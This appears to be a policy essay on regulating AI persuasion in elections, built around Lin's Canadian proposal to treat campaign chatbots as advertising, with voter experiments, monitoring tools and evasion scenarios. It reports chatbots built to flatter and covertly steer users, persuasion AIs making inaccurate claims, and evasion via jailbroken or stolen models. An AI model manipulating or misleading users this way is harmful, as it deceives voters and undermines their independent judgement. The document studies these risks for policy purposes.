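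Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog on 150 people. It is an animated dog in the browser that alerts the user when a chatbot starts flattering them or favouring a brand. People followed 72% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without it and 54% when they received alerts during the conversation. Making them also write a response to each alert added no clear benefit. The alerts worked even though people remained bad at spotting manipulation themselves, and 80% of all participants never flagged a reply. AI Watchdog's detector is an open-weight model, so future versions could run on the user's own device without sending private conversations to another company, though a strict ban on open models would make that harder.

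Both teams tested their tools on chatbots that were built to manipulate, so the results don't show how people would fare if a tool wrongly flagged an honest adviser as manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention earlier research in which fact-checking monitors made mistakes and steered people away from accurate information. Tools that look for manipulative tactics would also struggle with the nurse's chatbot, which was polite and truthful. An assistant could help her only by finding the missing revenue estimate, so it would need to be good at research as well as at spotting flattery.

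A cheap assistant may not be able to protect its user from misleading arguments. Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge their debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the arguments. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fell from 85% to 79%, though this may be due to chance. If an assistant is easier to mislead than its user, a persuader can target the assistant instead.

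Even a very capable assistant could do harm by obeying its user. Finnveden worries that people may use assistants to shield themselves from views that may be correct, and adds that communities might press their members to do so. A strict religious group could expect every family to install an assistant that removes criticism of its leaders. A teenager in that group, like the target of a covert persuader, would never see the counter-arguments that exist.

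The danger is greatest when a filter removes arguments because of their conclusions. Finnveden cites researcher Tom Davidson's proposal to train AI to recognise arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. An assistant trained this way could warn the teenager about emotional blackmail from her own side as well as from critics. Flagging a suspicious argument would also be safer than hiding it, because she could still read it and disagree with the warning. Neither measure helps if her parents choose the settings.

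People also have to trust such a tool when it contradicts them. Finnveden thinks this trust will be easier to build early, before anyone knows which side of each controversy the tools will favour, because people will be tempted to deny that an AI is reliable once it disagrees with them. There may not be much time left to build it. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's political bias, but Donald Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and prominent Democrats have also questioned its neutrality.

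## A Canadian proposal to regulate campaign chatbots as advertising

Canada already limits what parties may spend on persuading voters and requires them to put their names on their advertisements. *Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's policy brief for the Quebec institute Mila, proposes applying these rules to campaign chatbots. Parties could still use chatbots, but they would have to account for the money they spend on them and tell voters who was behind the conversation. The proposal relies heavily on experiments that Lin and others ran during elections in three countries.

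### The voter experiments

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with an AI that argued for one of two leading candidates. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election. The Canadians each named the issue that mattered most to them, then discussed it with an AI that supported either the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. They rated their preference from 0 (strongly Carney) to 100 (strongly Poilievre) before and after the conversation.

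Afterwards, people who had talked with the pro-Poilievre AI were 10.0 points closer to Poilievre than people who had talked with the pro-Carney AI. The gap was 9.9 points in Poland and only 2.9 in the United States, perhaps because Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump. Each gap combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so a single Canadian AI moved people by about 5 points on average. The 12.9 points in the contest with human experts came from a comparison with a control group, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 10.0-point gap.

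When the researchers told the Canadian AIs to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank from 10.0 points to about 4. They also found no clear difference in persuasiveness between the three models they used, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. DeepSeek and Meta publish weights, so someone using their models to evade a restriction on hosted models might have lost little persuasiveness.

Lin's brief features a more striking result, that at least 1 in 13 voters switched their votes. It gives 1 in 11 for the pro-Carney AI and 1 in 13 for the pro-Poilievre AI, without showing the calculation. These figures probably exclude people who already planned to vote for the AI's candidate, because the researchers excluded them when they calculated switching in their replies to referees, published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). Among everyone who talked with the pro-Carney AI, the share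 who would vote for Carney's party rose by 5.0 percentage points. If 45% had already planned to do so, the 5 points came from the other 55%, and 5 out of 55 is 1 in 11. The result also depends on which conversations are counted, since the pro-Poilievre AI raised Poilievre's share by 7.2 points with its normal instructions but by 2.5 when it argued without facts.

This method tends to exaggerate the AI's effect. People who don't support a candidate at the start can only stay that way or switch to the candidate, so those who would have switched anyway look as if the AI persuaded them. The Canadian experiment had no group that chatted about a neutral subject, which would have shown how many such people there were. The researchers also told participants the experiment's purpose before the election, to avoid influencing the result, so the switches are stated intentions, not votes. In the United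 States, the AIs raised their candidates' shares by only 2.1 and 1.4 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the researcher Argyle, who thinks the American chatbots mainly changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate.

It is unclear how suspicious the participants were. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the researchers write that they told participants in the American experiment that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. If the Canadians were told the same, the experiment resembled a campaign that hides its purpose, and requiring the sponsor to be named might have weakened the effect.

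In all three countries, the AIs that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Another AI system did most of the fact-checking. It marked down a claim that Trump's tax reforms had produced substantial growth, for example, because much of that growth continued a trend from before his presidency. The researchers found no link between accuracy and persuasiveness. Lin's warning that the most persuasive chatbots are also more likely to mislead comes instead from the work of Hackenburg and colleagues.

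These results make a legal duty of truthfulness politically awkward. Even if officials applied it fairly, they would probably find more violations by right-wing campaigns, which would accuse them of bias. Lin's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it regulates money and disclosure.

### Lin's five recommendations

Under Canadian rules, an online message normally counts as advertising only if it has a "placement cost", meaning that someone pays, or normally would pay, to put it in front of an audience. A chatbot that a party puts on its own website or runs by text message has no placement cost. The party must still report what it spent on the chatbot during an election, but it doesn't have to put its name on the conversation, and the chatbot won't appear in the public registers of political ads that large platforms keep. Outside the regulated periods before and during an election, the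 advertising rules don't apply.

Lin makes five recommendations:

1. **Classification.** Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, would issue guidance that chatbots promoting or opposing a party or candidate are a regulated activity. Lin compares them to canvassers, whose work the law already covers, and to paid influencers.
2. **Paid distribution.** A chatbot would count as advertising if the campaign paid another website to host it, a platform to promote it, or a firm to deliver conversations.
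3. **Spending.** Campaigns would list their chatbot costs separately, including development, computing and human oversight. Development costs would count towards the spending limit even if the party built the chatbot before the election.
4. **Notices and records.** During regulated periods, the chatbot would constantly display that it is an AI and who sponsors it. The sponsor would keep written instructions covering what the chatbot may promote and which claims it may not make, and show them to officials on request.
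5. **Year-round disclosure.** Partisan chatbots would have to display the same notices between elections.

Elections Canada could carry out the first three through guidance, while the other two need legislation. Lin would exempt news organisations, academic research and individual voters who use AI for non-commercial purposes.

The second recommendation needs to define more clearly which chatbots count as advertising. Lin suggests that the computing cost of each conversation resembles a placement cost. If officials agreed, every campaign chatbot would count as advertising, but Lin also accepts that a chatbot on a party's own website generally doesn't.

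The spending limit would restrain chatbots that need ads to find listeners far more than chatbots that people seek out themselves. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation, nearly all of it for ads. At that rate, $100,000 would buy about 27,000 conversations. If people came to the chatbot unprompted, each conversation would cost only five cents in computing, and the same money would buy two million. A party with a popular website could talk to a very large number of voters without getting near its limit.

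If the retired nurse lived in Canada and a party ran the wealth-tax chatbot, Lin's rules would require the party's name to appear throughout the conversation. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the law, could read the chatbot's instructions to find out whether the party had told it to leave out the lower revenue estimate. If the chatbot left out the estimate without being told to, the Commissioner couldn't learn that from the instructions, and Lin doesn't ask sponsors to keep transcripts. The rules might not apply if an independent group ran the chatbot and it never favoured a party or candidate.

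The proposal has better legal prospects in Canada than it would in the United States, where Huang and Liu expect most laws on AI election content to fail. Canadian courts have upheld limits on campaign spending because the limits make elections fairer, and Lin argues that the same reasoning applies to spending on chatbots.

### What Parliament has discussed

Elections Canada recommended in 2024 that all AI-generated election messages carry a clear marker, whether or not anyone paid to distribute them. It does not appear to have adopted Lin's broader reading of the advertising rules.

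The government's election bill, C-25, would ban deepfakes of candidates that are meant to mislead, according to CityNews' *Election bill takes aim at deepfakes, long ballots, threats to nomination contests* (2026). This ban wouldn't affect an ordinary campaign chatbot, but other parts of the bill would make rules like Lin's easier to enforce. The bill would forbid parties to accept donations that are hard to trace, such as cryptocurrency and prepaid cards, and raise the maximum administrative fine for an organisation from $5,000 to $100,000. It would also apply the ban on improper foreign influence year-round.

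In October 2026 a House of Commons committee began studying AI and Canada's democratic institutions. Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* reports that the first witnesses were more worried about general assistants than about campaign chatbots. Aengus Bridgman, a political scientist at McGill University, estimated that 40% of Quebec voters had asked chatbots for information about the province's recent election. Most Quebec newsrooms block chatbots from collecting their articles, so the chatbots relied on other sources. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from a single hobby website that was full of errors and that its owner had built with AI.

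On 3 November the chief electoral officer, Stéphane Perrault, testified before the same committee, according to Elections Canada's *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer before the Standing Committee* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Elections chief issues warning about AI’s influence on voters* (2026) reports his warning that voters are now more likely to ask AI for candidates' names or polling places than to visit Elections Canada's website. He called for labels that distinguish official information from AI-generated material.

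Lin's rules wouldn't have helped in Quebec, since nobody was campaigning through ChatGPT or the hobby website. Bridgman suggested a separate duty on AI companies to put more effort into answers about elections, as they already do for some questions about safety. This would require some extra computing but wouldn't restrict anyone's speech.

### Citations, consistency and paid answers

Finnveden would regulate what a campaign's chatbot tells people as well as who pays for it. If campaigns had to cite a source for every claim, they would probably do so rather than drop the facts, since avoiding facts cut the chatbots' persuasive effect by more than half in Canada. But the AI systems that beat the debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and few voters would check that many sources. The rule might do more good by making campaigns check their material and giving journalists sources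 to follow up. Even so, the nurse's chatbot could comply by citing a good source for the higher estimate.

His other main rule, that a chatbot must take the same positions with every user, seems unlikely to hinder honest campaigns much. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some AIs to use arguments with broad appeal instead of tailoring them to the listener, and this did not clearly make the AIs less persuasive. An auditor could check compliance by posing as a pensioner and then as a business owner and comparing the answers. That would expose a chatbot that promised higher pensions to one and pension cuts to the other, but not one that talked to them about different subjects.

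Finnveden suggests running experiments to measure how much such rules hinder an AI that is spreading false beliefs and how much less useful they make an honest one. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be accurate, and the instruction did well by this standard because it weakened the model's promotion of conspiracy theories far more than its debunking of them.

Finnveden's proposed limits on paying an AI company to change its chatbot's answers have become more urgent as advertising moves into chatbots. Erikson notes that OpenAI is testing ads in ChatGPT and warns that chatbots could suggest sponsored political content. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, Kopp (2026) surveyed nine companies and found that seven were confirmed or likely to be showing ads in AI chats, using the chats to target ads elsewhere, or both.

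A ban on paid answers would protect voters from the kind of hidden promotion that worked so well in the e-book experiment. It would not stop a company from favouring a party for its own reasons, or stop someone from influencing chatbots' answers by setting up websites for them to quote. The owner of the Quebec hobby site apparently influenced their answers this way unintentionally.

### Duties on distributors and access for auditors

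Distributors include social networks, firms that send bulk texts, and businesses that sell advertising. A law could require them to check who is buying political messages, keep payment records and look for networks of fake accounts, regardless of which model wrote the messages.

Another Canadian bill, C-34, would put safety duties on chatbot operators. *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, explains that the bill covers services that are open to the public in Canada and can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, whatever their makers intended. That would probably include general assistants such as ChatGPT, and perhaps a campaign chatbot that voters could return to and chat with like a friend. The duties wouldn't apply to someone who runs a model privately and pastes its replies into a forum, because he isn't offering the public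 a chatbot.

Auditors and researchers need data from both chatbot operators and social networks. Outsiders can test how a chatbot answers, but only its operator knows how many real voters received each answer. A social network can see whom a fake account contacted. Finnveden also wants independent evaluators to check popular models for truthfulness and certify those that pass. The main danger is to privacy, because chat records can reveal people's political opinions, so researchers should normally receive them without identifying details.

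### The options against each way of evading them

The table compares these options with a ban on campaign chatbots, a speed cap like the one in the debating experiment, and conditions on the release of open models. The middle columns show whether each option would still work against someone who used an open model, a stolen one or a jailbroken hosted one.

| Option | Whom it binds | Open model | Stolen model | Jailbroken hosted model | Cost to lawful speakers |
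|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on campaign chatbots | Campaigns and AI companies | Only if officials can find the user | Only if officials can find the user | Yes, if the company notices | High: they lose the tool |
| Spending records | Parties, candidates and other regulated groups | Yes, for domestic campaigns | Yes, for domestic campaigns | Yes, for domestic campaigns | Bookkeeping, hardest on small campaigns |
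| AI and sponsor notices | Sponsors of partisan chatbots | Only if officials can find the sponsor | Only if officials can find the sponsor | Only if officials can find the sponsor | Low, unless notices put voters off |
| Citations and consistent positions | Campaigns that run chatbots | Only for declared chatbots | Only for declared chatbots | Only for declared chatbots | Moderate: they must check every claim |
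| Limits on paid answers | AI companies and their sponsors | No | No | No | Low: they lose one kind of advertising |
| Speed cap | Companies that host campaign chatbots | No | No | Partly, since the company controls the delay | Moderate: voters learn less per conversation |
| Conditions on open releases | Developers and websites that host models | Only for future models | No | No | Fewer cheap models for charities and researchers |
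| Duties on distributors | Platforms, texting firms and ad sellers | Yes, if they spot the operation | Yes, if they spot the operation | Yes, if they spot the operation | Mistaken removals and less anonymity |
| Access for auditors | AI companies and platforms | Through platform data only | Through platform data only | Yes, through the AI company's records too | Some loss of privacy |

Spending audits are the clearest example of how enforcement depends on who is evading the rules. Suppose a Canadian party secretly runs a downloaded model during an election. It rents computers for $4,000 and pays a firm $60,000 to text voters, but reports neither cost. An auditor who compared the party's bank statements with its official return would find $64,000 unreported and could ask the suppliers what they had sold. She wouldn't need to know which model the party had used or prove that a machine wrote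 the texts. If the party used stolen weights, it would still have to run them somewhere, and if it jailbroke a hosted model, it would still have to pay for the texts. Audits are weaker against a volunteer with a laptop and a free model, who may spend almost nothing.

Foreign intelligence services don't file spending returns with Elections Canada, and Canadian auditors can't get their bank records. The GRU reportedly helped pay for CopyCop's servers, but a Canadian auditor would not have seen the payment. C-25's stricter rules on foreign influence would let prosecutors bring more charges against such operators, but wouldn't bring them to Canada to face those charges. Spending records help against foreign operators mainly when they buy something from a Canadian business, such as advertising or bulk texts, so the records work best alongside duties on distributors. They are useless against an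 operator who gets attention for free, as Storm-1516 apparently did with its video about James Talarico.

### Rules that evaders will ignore

A fair objection is that these rules, like a ban, can be enforced only against people officials can find. Honest parties would show the notices, check the citations and keep the records, while a covert operator would do none of this and might persuade more people as a result.

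The notices could put honest campaigns at a disadvantage. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a plain AI label did not make the chatbot less persuasive, but showing people its instructions halved its effect. The effect of Lin's notice, which names the sponsor, would probably fall between the two. If the notice halved the honest chatbot's effect in the earlier worked example, from 13 points to 6.5, that chatbot would be less persuasive than both the evader's chatbot (9.75) and a human canvasser (8).

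But the honest campaign could still use AI to reach more people, which a ban would prevent. Suppose the evader reaches ten times as many people as human canvassers could. If the honest campaign used AI to match that reach, then even with the notice at its most damaging, enforcement would have to remove only a third of the evader's audience to erase its advantage, compared with about 92% under a ban. So the middle course is much less vulnerable to evasion than a ban, if honest campaigns can actually use AI to reach more people.

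The notices would also make some covert chatbots easier to remove. Once every lawful campaign chatbot names its sponsor, a platform can remove one that has no notice without deciding whether it is manipulative. The platform would still have to recognise that the account was a chatbot, and the operator could put a false name on the notice. But if the operator used a real party's name, that party would have good reason to report it.
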